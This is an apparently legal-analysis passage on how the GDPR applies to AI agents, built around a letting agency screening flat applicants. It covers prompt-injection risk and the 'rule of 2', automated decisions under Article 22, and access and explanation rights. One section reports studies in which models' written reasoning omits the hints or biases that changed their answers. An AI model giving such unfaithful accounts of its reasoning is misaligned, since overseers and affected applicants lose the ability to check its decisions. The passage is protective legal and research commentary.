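By this reasoning, a successful prompt injection does not automatically put the letting agency in breach of Article 32. The agency would have to explain how it protected the other applicants' documents from instructions in a stranger's email. Telling the model to ignore suspicious text is weak evidence of protection, since prompt injection works by getting round such instructions. A limit outside the model is stronger evidence, such as software that lets the AI agent email attachments only to the agency's own staff. The agency would also struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because a regulator has described it in public guidance.

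### The rule of 2

The AEPD recommends a minimum safeguard called the "rule of 2". It began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and several authors, including Meta, later adapted it to agents. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of these three features at once:

- It processes material that could contain an attack.
- It can access sensitive information or personal data.
- It can act without human approval.

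The letting agency's agent has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, can open the tenant database and sends messages by itself. The AEPD says nobody should allow such a configuration. The agency could have an employee approve every email. It could also use a separate agent for questions about viewing times, which could access a calendar but not applications or tenant records. The agency can't realistically restrict the agent to trusted material, since applicants are strangers.

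How well the rule works depends on what counts as an action. The AEPD's examples include sending a reply, changing long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another place within the organisation. Opening a web page should count too, because the request can send data outside the organisation. If an agency requires approval for emails but lets its agent browse freely, the agent may still have all three features.

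Approval also has limits, because an employee who confirms 60 routine emails in a row may miss the one that goes to a stranger. The AEPD warns that people tend to trust automated systems. Showing the employee the recipient and attachments, and asking for approval only when a message is unusual, would probably work better than asking after every step.

Splitting the work between two agents helps only if the harmful text cannot pass from one to the other. The first agent could read applications and return only an income figure and a moving date, which software checks before the second agent receives them. If the first agent writes a free-text summary instead, the summary may include the hidden instruction.

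The AEPD presents the rule as a starting point for cybersecurity, not a test of GDPR compliance. An agent with only two of the features can still send the wrong payslip to an applicant called Müller.

A small agency can only choose among the settings its supplier's product offers. Article 32 already requires the software company, as a processor, to keep the data secure, but Article 25, on data protection by design, binds only controllers. The Council's June draft would extend Article 25 to processors, which would make the software company directly responsible for designing safeguards like these into the agent.

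## When an agent's output is an automated decision

A letting agency can have a lawful basis, keep its data secure and still breach the GDPR by letting its AI agent decide who gets the flat. Article 22 restricts automated decisions about people. It applies only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person, or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

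The GDPR does not define "decision", but recital 71 gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The recital adds that a decision may include a "measure". An agent can therefore make a decision without sending a formal refusal, for example by leaving somebody off a shortlist.

The second condition covers any software, including a spreadsheet that rejects everyone who earns less than 3,300 euros a month. It also covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as reliability, health or financial situation.

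The third condition is the hardest to apply. Cancelling a lease has legal effects, but most of what an agent does to people has none. To judge whether other effects are "similarly significant", the AEPD uses a test from guidelines the EU's regulators adopted in 2017. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact or, in the most extreme cases, exclude people or discriminate against them.

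Being refused a flat probably counts as a "similarly significant" effect under Article 22, even though 59 of the 60 applicants will be refused whoever decides, and can apply elsewhere. The same is true of most job applications, and recital 71 names online recruitment as an example. Where flats are scarce, an applicant may not find a home if several agencies' software rejects them for the same reason.

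### The exceptions and the conditions attached to them

Article 22(2) allows automated decisions in three situations.

**The contract exception** applies only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and a controller. The regulators' 2017 guidelines give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically sift them without software. Necessity is harder to show for sixty applications for a flat, which one person could review in a morning. The tenant also signs the lease with the flat's owner rather than the agency, so the exception fits only if the owner is also a controller, which is arguable.

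**A law authorises the decision.** EU or national law can permit automated decisions, for example to detect tax evasion, if it also lays down suitable safeguards. A letting agency is unlikely to find a law that permits automated decisions about tenants.

**The data subject has given explicit consent.** Applicants' consent is no freer here than under Article 6, but relying on it is more realistic if the agency offers every applicant a review by a person instead and treats them equally whichever they choose.

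Even when the contract or consent exception applies, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. According to recital 71, an automated decision should not concern a child.

Human intervention under Article 22(3) comes after the decision, at the request of the person affected. It differs from human involvement before the decision, which can take the decision outside Article 22 altogether. A "request a review" button in a rejection email is therefore a safeguard for automated decisions that are already lawful, and adding one does not make an unlawful decision lawful.

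Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may be based on special category data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases only with suitable safeguards. If the agent ranks an applicant lower because of its note "income gap, probably illness", the agency can't rely on the contract exception. A language model, unlike rules-based software, doesn't show which information it used. Nobody can easily tell whether one sentence about chemotherapy influenced the ranking, which is another reason to filter out such sentences before the model receives them.

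### How a credit score became a decision

The leading judgment on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), known as *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave like the rest of the group.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020, so she sued the regulator in the Wiesbaden administrative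 court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though a score doesn't grant or refuse a loan by itself. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and the calculation was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had also found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases, so the score affected them significantly.

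The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

This second argument is easier to accept than the first. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it is less clear that a score can be a decision, and that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score might therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and only information when sent to another. SCHUFA may not know which it is in each case, because it does not run either bank.

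Before the judgment, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 banned certain automated decisions or only gave people a right to object to them. Its wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, supports the second reading. The Court held that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The article's structure supports the Court's reading, because a list of permitted cases would make little sense if every automated decision were lawful until somebody objected. The article's purpose also supports it, because a rejected applicant has no reason to suspect that software made the decision, and a right to object would mainly protect people who already knew that it had.

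The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. The Court added that such a national law cannot set aside the GDPR's general principles or fix the result of the balancing test in advance.

### When someone follows the agent's recommendation

A model that writes "recommend 17, reject the rest" has evaluated people much as a credit score does, but in words. How *SCHUFA* applies depends on who acts on the recommendation.

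If an agency uses one agent to rank applicants and another to send rejections based on the ranking, the whole chain is one automated decision, because no person takes part and the agency controls both steps. Calling the second agent a "reviewer" does not change this, because only human involvement counts under Article 22.

The chain is closer to *SCHUFA* if it spans more than one company. A tenant-screening company might run its own agent and send the verdict "unsuitable" to the letting agency's agent, which rejects the applicant. If the screening company is a controller, it is itself taking an automated decision and needs its own exception under Article 22(2). Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score for others. This includes the credit agency that supplies scores to the letting agency's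 agent, if the letting agency rejects nearly everyone below a certain score. But as long as the US company that runs the model is only a processor, the decision is the letting agency's.

In the most common case, an employee follows the output of the agency's own agent. The gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller here, since the agency can find out how its agent works and tell the applicant. But if the employee's approval is only a formality, the applicant does not need to rely on *SCHUFA*, because the agency's final decision is itself based solely on automated processing.

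It is difficult to say whether an agent's recommendation is an automated decision when an employee reads every file carefully and still agrees with the agent 98% of the time. The Court looked only at how often a low score led to a refusal, not at how carefully bank staff considered loan applications. On a strict reading, the recommendation would therefore be an automated decision despite the employee's care. That seems too strict within one organisation, because a good agent would then cause more legal trouble than a bad one that employees constantly overrule. Mondaq also treats the practical meaning of "draws strongly" as an open question. A high rate of agreement is better understood as evidence that the agency has to explain, for instance with records of what the employee read and why she agreed.

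Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to advice within a single organisation (Ro 2021/04/0010). Austria's public employment service had developed software that sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work, and the grouping would influence the support they received. Counsellors had the final say, and a lower court had considered this enough to avoid an automated decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It held that calculating the chances could itself be an automated decision if it determined the result, so the lower court had to examine how much counsellors would rely on the calculation. An employee using an agent's shortlist is in a similar position to a counsellor using the software's forecast, although the ruling does not bind courts outside Austria.

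The Court of Justice considered automated credit assessments again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), which concerned the explanation a person can demand. The case began when a person was refused a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month, which suggests that the sums involved need not be large. There is no known judgment of the Court on an AI agent's recommendation.

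### What counts as human involvement

The regulators' guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises them as requiring that the person have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. According to a passage from the guidelines reproduced in Dutch on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University blog, a decision is not based solely on automated processing if the reviewer takes other factors into account when making the final decision.

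In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in three linked judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers, mostly from London, wanted to know how the companies' software assigned passengers, calculated fares and estimated how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. Some had lost their Uber accounts after the software flagged them for suspected fraud.

The court found that Article 22 covered several of these processes: assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores, and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. One missed ride costs a driver little, but software that assigns every ride largely determines what the driver earns. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that makes hundreds of small choices about one person, such as which repair requests to answer first.

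Uber argued that people had made the decisions to deactivate accounts. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company said that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two of its members had to agree. The district court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

The appeal court, however, found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown what its reviewers contributed in these cases or what qualifications they had. The court did reject one driver's request, Metikoš notes.

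Deployers can learn more from the contrast between the two courts than from the phrase "purely symbolic". Both courts heard about the same two-person procedure, but only the appeal court asked for proof of what it achieved. An agency with the policy "an employee reviews all rejections" has also described a procedure, but it needs to be able to show a file in which the employee found something the agent had missed.

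In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over its treatment of drivers in France between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 drivers. Uber's software had temporarily blocked some accounts on suspicion of fraud, and had blocked others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, no human intervened at all, and the effect was significant because blocked drivers could not earn money through the app.

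Uber disputes part of this, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet (EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

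The authority found no human involvement at all, so its decision gives little guidance on how thorough a human review must be. It does suggest that a temporary measure can be significant, and that a rule people set in advance is not enough human involvement, since Uber's staff presumably chose the ratings at which drivers lost their accounts. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

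### What the passenger screening case adds

*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022) is the Court of Justice's clearest statement on self-learning software. An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger data to national units that look for terrorists and serious criminals. The units compare the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", such as patterns of travel. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

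The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention and review. It also noted that such systems are opaque. If nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result effectively in court.

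The directive also requires a person to check every match individually. This check matters because in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the systems flagged turned out on review to be false matches. The Court required member states to give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria, to document the reviews, and to let the reviewer's conclusion prevail over the software's.

The ban on self-learning systems does not apply to the letting agency. The Court based the ban on the word "pre-determined", which Article 22 does not contain, and on the exceptional reach of a system the state uses to screen nearly all air passengers. Many agents also fall outside the Court's description of self-learning, because their model does not change while they work. An agent with long-term memory comes closer to that description. If it saves the note "applicants with short contracts often cancel"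 and uses it to rank the next group, it has changed its own criteria without anyone's approval.

The requirements for the review are easier to apply here, but only as an argument. An agency that gives employees written criteria, records their reasons and lets them overrule the agent can argue much more strongly that a person made the decision. Without the criteria, an employee told to "check the agent's work" has no standard to check it against.

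### Sorting an agent's actions

The name of an action says little about whether Article 22 applies. What matters is what happens to the person next.

| What the agent does with no review | Article 22? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects an applicant for the flat | Probably | The applicant loses the chance of a home. |
| Refuses to return a former tenant's 2,200-euro deposit | Probably | The sum is large, and the tenant may have a legal right to it. |
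| Declines a 15-euro refund for a spare key | Probably not | The effect is small for most people. |
| Ranks 60 applicants for an employee who studies all 60 files | Probably not | The employee decides, unless she simply follows the ranking. |
| Ranks 60 applicants for an employee who opens only the top ten | Probably | For the other 50, the ranking is a rejection. |
| Files a message under "repairs" | No | An employee still reads it and decides what to do. |
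| Files an application under "incomplete", in a folder nobody opens | Probably | The effect is the same as a rejection. |

Deployers are most likely to overlook ranking and filing as possible decisions, because both look like office work. They can find such cases quickly by asking who will look at the people the agent has put aside.

The AEPD gives the harmless example of an agent that searches the internet for events, summarises them and sends the summaries to employees according to the interests they have declared. This process is automated and uses personal data, but it does not produce an automated decision under Article 22.

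The regulator also warns against assuming that an action is safe because it falls outside Article 22. An agent that emails a rental applicant's bank statements to the wrong landlord makes no decision about anyone, but it may cause more harm than rejecting the application would.

The AEPD recommends designing such actions to be reversible. The letting agency could hold outgoing emails for 15 minutes so that an employee can stop them, and have the agent archive files instead of deleting them. Reversibility is less useful for decisions about people, because an applicant may have taken a worse flat by the time the agency withdraws a rejection.

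### Fifty rejections in four minutes

The letting agency's AI agent recommends ten of the 60 applicants for a viewing and rejects the other 50. It shows an employee a list of the 50 with a one-line reason for each. She scrolls through the list and presses "confirm all" after four minutes, and the agent sends the emails.

The reviewer spent an average of 4.8 seconds on each person. The GDPR sets no minimum review time, and she had the authority to overrule the agent. But she saw only the agent's own summaries, so she could not have noticed if it had misread a payslip or overlooked a landlord's letter. How much this matters depends on why the agent rejected each person.

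| Reason for rejection | People | What a real review involves | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant has withdrawn | 12 | Reading one sentence from the applicant's email | About 2 minutes in total |
| Income below three times the rent | 23 | Opening the payslip and checking for a second income or a guarantor | 46 minutes, at 2 minutes each |
| "Unreliable", according to the agent's reading of references | 15 | Reading the references and the applicant's own account | 90 minutes, at 6 minutes each |

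The 12 withdrawals are not a problem, because the people themselves decided to withdraw. If the list quoted their emails, a few seconds was enough to check each one.

The 23 income cases are less mechanical. The agency's rule is clear, but somebody has to consider whether it fits the person. For example, a nurse may earn too little on her last payslip even though she starts a better-paid job next month. The employee did not open any payslips, so the software alone applied the rule.

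The 15 judgements about reliability are the clearest breach, because the agent evaluated people's character from text and nobody can assess a reference in 4.8 seconds without opening it. A single misreading, such as "missed two rent payments", could decide the result.

The agency has therefore probably taken automated decisions about 38 people. The contract exception fails because an employee could have done the work in a little over two hours. No law authorises the decisions, and nobody gave explicit consent. Under *SCHUFA*, the decisions are unlawful even if none of the 38 complains.

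The employee's trust in an agent that had performed well before is a reason to choose that agent, but it does not show that anyone considered the person affected by the decision. Uber's reviewers presumably trusted their fraud software too. The agency's best argument is that the employee exercised judgment by relying on the agent's record, and a court might give this some weight if the agency had tested the agent on similar applications.

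The agency can easily put this right while the flat is still empty. It can tell the 38 applicants that it is looking at their applications again, have the employee review the files, and offer viewings to anyone the agent wrongly excluded. For the next flat, it could remove the "confirm all" button and show the employee the documents before the agent's verdict, so that she forms her own view. The AEPD suggests reducing bias by hiding certain details from human reviewers, and these could include names and photographs. The agency could also have the agent extract incomes and moving dates into a table without rejecting anyone. This would still save the employee most of the reading and let her compare 60 people fairly quickly.

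### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of the cases in which a controller may take them. The three exceptions and the safeguards in Article 22(3) would remain, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could also take it.

Since *SCHUFA*, the Court has treated Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so the change from a right to a list matters less than it seems. The addition to the contract exception matters much more. An employee could review 60 applications in a morning, which currently counts strongly against the agency but would be irrelevant under the Commission's wording. The agency would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a lease, but somebody always has to choose a tenant before a lease is signed.

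The Commission wanted legal certainty, and that aim has some merit because few businesses can tell today how many applications are too many for people to handle. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi objects that the proposal would weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. The objection is convincing in the case of applicants who don't know that software rejected them, because they would depend on safeguards that work only if somebody asks for them.

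The member states' first draft, of February 2026, appears to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22, as EDRi noted at the time. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, recital 38 of a later draft specified that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing of their data, with exceptions. This is closer to the current law than to the Commission's text.

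The wording of Article 22 in the Council's October 2026 position is unconfirmed. In Parliament, a joint draft report published on 25 June 2026 largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Commission's version therefore has little visible support in either institution, although negotiators could still revive it.

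Even if they did, the letting agency would save less work than it might hope. Any of the 50 rejected applicants could ask for human intervention, and the agency would need an employee with the time, documents and authority to change the decision.

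## Notices, access requests and explanations

The GDPR requires controllers to inform people when obtaining their data, answer their access requests, and explain automated decisions, so that people can use their rights.

### Where the data came from

Article 13 covers data that a controller collects from the data subject, and requires a notice at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data from other sources and allows more time. Under both articles, the notice must identify the controller and state the purposes, the lawful basis, the recipients, the retention period, any transfer outside the EU, the data subject's rights and any automated decisions. An Article 14 notice must also state the types of data and their source.

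A Swedish case about body cameras (C-422/24) shows when Article 13 applies and when Article 14 does. Ticket inspectors in Stockholm wore cameras that filmed throughout their shifts and soon overwrote the footage unless an inspector saved it. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Swedish regulator fined the transport company 16 million kronor, including 4 million for informing passengers inadequately. The company argued that Article 14 applied. The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2025, because the source of the data determines which article applies, and the passengers were the source even though they did nothing to provide the data. Applying Article 14 would have let companies film people first and inform them later.

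If the letting agency's AI agent chats with applicants and records how long each one takes to reply, Article 13 applies to that record as well as to the applicants' payslips. The Court of Justice noted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that data generated by the controller itself fall under Article 14, so that article applies to the agent's conclusions, such as the note "income gap, probably illness".

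The controller must give an Article 14 notice within a reasonable period after obtaining the data, and within one month at most. If the controller contacts the person or discloses the data to another recipient sooner, the notice is due by then. Processors count as recipients, so a literal reading would require the notice by the time an email's text reaches the model provider. That would leave any controller that uses hosted software almost none of the month, and no known judgment goes that far. The literal reading is still a reason to prepare the notice before the agent starts.

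### What the agency owes the 38 people in its mailbox

The agent's broad mailbox search returned messages from 38 people. All of them had written to the agency, so Article 13 probably governs what they wrote about themselves. Article 13 has no exception for disproportionate effort, so the agency may leave out only information that a person already has.

Most of the 38 people wrote before they could have heard of the agent. According to the AEPD, a controller must inform people if an agent adds recipients of their data or changes storage periods, and must tell them about any new purpose before using their data for it.

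| Who wrote | People | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 26 | Put a notice in the advertisement and in the automatic reply, mentioning the agent, the model provider, the transfer to the US and any automated decisions |
| Employers and former landlords | 5 | Add a short notice to the request for a reference |
| Former tenants and neighbours | 5 | Leave their messages out of the search |
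| The flat's owner | 1 | Update the information that came with the management contract |
| An employee | 1 | Update the staff notice, which should also cover what the agent's log records about employees |

The agency did not need to read the messages of former tenants and neighbours to choose a tenant, and notifying those people would not make the reading lawful.

The notices can be short. In the Swedish case, the Court of Justice accepted a layered approach, with the most important information on a warning sign and the rest in an easily accessible place, according to its press release, *GDPR* (2025). An automatic reply could follow the same approach with two sentences and a link.

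Article 14 applies to people whom the messages only mention, such as the partner on a joint bank statement. The agency need not inform them if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect their interests in other ways, including by publishing the information. Recital 62 lists the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place as factors to consider.

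An agent weakens the case for this exception because it can write 200 notices in a few minutes, so the agency can hardly claim that writing them is too much work. But the agent would first have to find an address for each person, which strengthens the case because it means collecting more data about people who are irrelevant to the task. A notice could also reveal something written in confidence, for example if an applicant's sister learns that the applicant has written about her illness. For passing mentions that the agent neither saves nor uses, a public notice is probably enough. The partner who wants to move into the flat is easy to reach through the applicant, so the agency should inform him.

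According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 authorities are checking compliance with transparency and information duties during 2026.

### Naming the recipients

Suppose applicant 22, one of the 15 people the agent rejected as "unreliable", asks the agency what it has done with her data. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the data and to information such as the purposes of the processing, the recipients, the source and the retention period.

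The leading judgment on recipients is the Court of Justice's *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (C-154/21, 2023). In January 2019 a man, RW, asked the Austrian postal company who had received his data. The company replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing, and referred him to a website. After he sued, it added that the recipients included advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties, but still named none. Two Austrian courts accepted this because Article 15 refers to "recipients or categories of recipient", which seemed to let the company choose which of the two to disclose.

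The Court of Justice let the data subject choose between learning who the recipients are and learning only their categories. It found the wording ambiguous, so it relied on the purpose of the right. Without knowing who the recipients were, RW could not check whether they were authorised or pursue his rights against them. A controller may name only categories if it cannot identify the recipients, in particular because they are not yet known, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

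The judgment contrasts this right with the duty to give notice, where the articles let controllers name either recipients or categories of recipient. The AEPD is stricter and wants controllers to identify any recipient that an agent adds. The letting agency may not know every recipient when it publishes its notice, but it has to know them all when applicant 22 asks. "IT service providers" would not be an adequate answer, because she is entitled to the names of the software company, the US model company and any website that received her name in a search.

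An agency that never recorded which websites its agent contacted has a weak argument that naming them is impossible. The Court's example of impossibility was recipients who are not yet known, whereas these websites have already received her data. A controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance. The agency therefore needs to log the recipients, even if it keeps little else.

### Whether an agent is more like an employee or an outside service

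The Court of Justice's *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023) is about staff access to personal data within an organisation. J.M. worked for a Finnish bank and was also its customer. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. He sent his request on 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, and the Court held that the GDPR's right of access applied even though his colleagues had looked at the data before then.

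The bank explained that J.M. advised a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname. It had checked whether J.M. was the debtor and had ruled out a conflict of interest, but it refused to name the employees. The Finnish regulator supported the bank because it considered that log data related to the employees and not to J.M.

The Court of Justice held that J.M. had a right to know the dates and purposes of the consultations. The controller may have to provide a copy of its log data, because logs show how often and how intensively the data were consulted, which helps the data subject judge whether the stated purpose is true. Employees who act under the controller's authority and on its instructions are not recipients. A data subject can learn their names only if this is essential for exercising his rights, and the controller must take the employees' rights into account. Since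 J.M. doubted the bank's explanation, the Court pointed him to the regulator, which can demand the information from the bank.

Like an employee, an agent works on the agency's instructions and inside its systems. Neither is a recipient, but the reason is simpler for an agent, since a recipient must be a person, authority or other body and software is none of these. The Court withheld the employees' names to protect their privacy, but an agent has no privacy to protect, so the agency has no similar reason to hide which agent opened a file or which version of the model it used.

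The companies behind the agent are legal persons that receive data, so *Österreichische Post* applies to them. A single tool call can therefore fall under both judgments.

| Who or what handled applicant 22's data | Recipient? | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The employee who gave the agent its goal | No, if she followed the agency's instructions | When and why, but her name only if it is essential |
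| The agent | No | When it used the data and for what purpose |
| The software company and the US model company | Yes | Their names |
| A former landlord whom the agent emailed about her | Yes | The landlord's name |

If the agency ran both the agent and the model on its own computers, the third row would disappear.

The AEPD adds that a duly justified access request can cover prompts, because one employee's prompt may set off many operations on personal data. If an employee typed "find a reason to reject 22", the record of that prompt would matter a great deal to the person it refers to.

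A raw log is rarely a good answer, since Article 12 requires information to be concise and easy to understand. The agency could group the entries, for example "on 14 May, between 10:02 and 10:19, the agent opened your reference three times to assess reliability", and offer the details on request. But the copy of her personal data must be complete, and the Court repeated in *Pankki S* that a general description is not a copy. The copy should include the agent's notes about her, with other applicants' details removed.

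### The refused phone contract

Access to data may not explain a decision, so for automated decisions Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Applicant 22 has this right even though the agency had no valid exception for deciding about her automatically, because the provision refers to automated decisions in general, not only lawful ones.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the leading judgment on what the person affected can demand. A mobile phone company refused a woman identified as CK a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection regulator ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrets prevented it from saying more.

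In October 2019 the Austrian court ruled against the credit agency, which had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That ruling became final, but the Vienna city authorities refused to enforce it because they thought the agency had already done enough, so CK sued the city. The second court appointed an expert, who said CK needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges that produced the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

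The information the credit agency had sent CK showed that her credit standing was very good, even though the actual assessment had led to her being refused a 10-euro contract.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned mainly that people cannot contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The controller's explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used and how, even if the process is complicated.

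Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court therefore didn't adopt the expert's list. It suggested that for a credit profile it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the credit agency had used a different assessment from the one it showed her, it would also have to explain the difference.

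A controller cannot refuse outright to give an explanation because it believes that doing so would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out because, as in *SCHUFA*, national law cannot fix the balance in advance.

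This procedure protects secrets well, but it is slow for applicants. CK's dispute over 10 euros a month was still in court more than five years after she had won the first case. When a letting agency uses an AI agent, the secret, such as the agent's standing instructions for assessing references, will often belong to the software company. The agency has to provide the explanation but may never have seen these instructions, so its contract with the software company should give it access to them.

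### An agent's written reasons

Many agents write text that looks like an explanation, such as several paragraphs about an applicant's income and references before recommending a rejection. If the agency keeps this text, it is personal data about applicant 22 and belongs in the copy of her data. It may not be an adequate explanation of the decision, because the Court requires the principles *actually* applied, and the text may not describe them.

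Experiments give good reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The questions had little in common with letting a flat, but the design is strong because the researchers knew that the hint had changed the answer.

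In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a situation closer to the agency's. They had several models decide which job applicants to interview, and varied details that signal race or gender. When the prompt included realistic material, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, so an employee who read only the reasons would have missed it.

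Other results are more reassuring. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, cannot be reporting a consistent reason. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in only 0.04%. The test catches only contradictions, so a model that favoured the same applicant for the same hidden reason every time would pass it.

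All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about a model that an agency uses today. But the experiments show that a fluent explanation can omit the factor that changed the result. A deployer that simply forwards the model's reasons therefore takes a risk similar to the one Dun & Bradstreet took when it sent CK a flattering profile that did not match the decision.

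Asking the model again afterwards is worse because an agent's runs differ, so a new answer may describe reasons for a decision that the first run never made. The AEPD warns that opaque agents can create an "illusion of reliability", in which a system seems consistent without solid evidence that its results are valid.

### What a deployer can still explain

The agency cannot describe everything that happened inside the model, but the Court did not ask for that. It can supply four other things:

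- **The inputs:** the documents and notes about applicant 22 that the model received.
- **The tool results:** what each search or query returned, including failed calls that sent the agent elsewhere.
- **The criteria:** the agency's own rules and the instructions it gave the agent.
- **The effect of changing one fact:** what the agent recommends if everything else stays the same.

The first three depend on records from the original run. Besides logs, the AEPD recommends recording the settings that control randomness, so that somebody can repeat the decision. The provider may still have replaced the model by then, which is a reason to answer requests quickly.

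The fourth requires a test. Suppose applicant 22's former landlord wrote that she was tidy and paid on time, but "complained twice about the heating". The agency runs the assessment 20 times with the full letter and 20 times without that remark. The agent rejects her 18 times with the remark and 3 times without it. This is much better evidence than an explanation generated by the model, because it measures the remark's effect on the outcomes directly.

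The test shows how sensitive the system is to the remark, but it cannot prove what decided the original run. Two facts may also matter only in combination, so that changing either one alone has no effect. Running the test also means processing her data again, which the agency can justify for answering her but not for experimenting on all 60 applicants.

Simple rules are easier to explain. If ordinary software checks whether income is at least three times the rent, the agency can say exactly why an applicant failed and by how much. An agency that keeps such rules out of the model does not need the 40 test runs.

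### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. This right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

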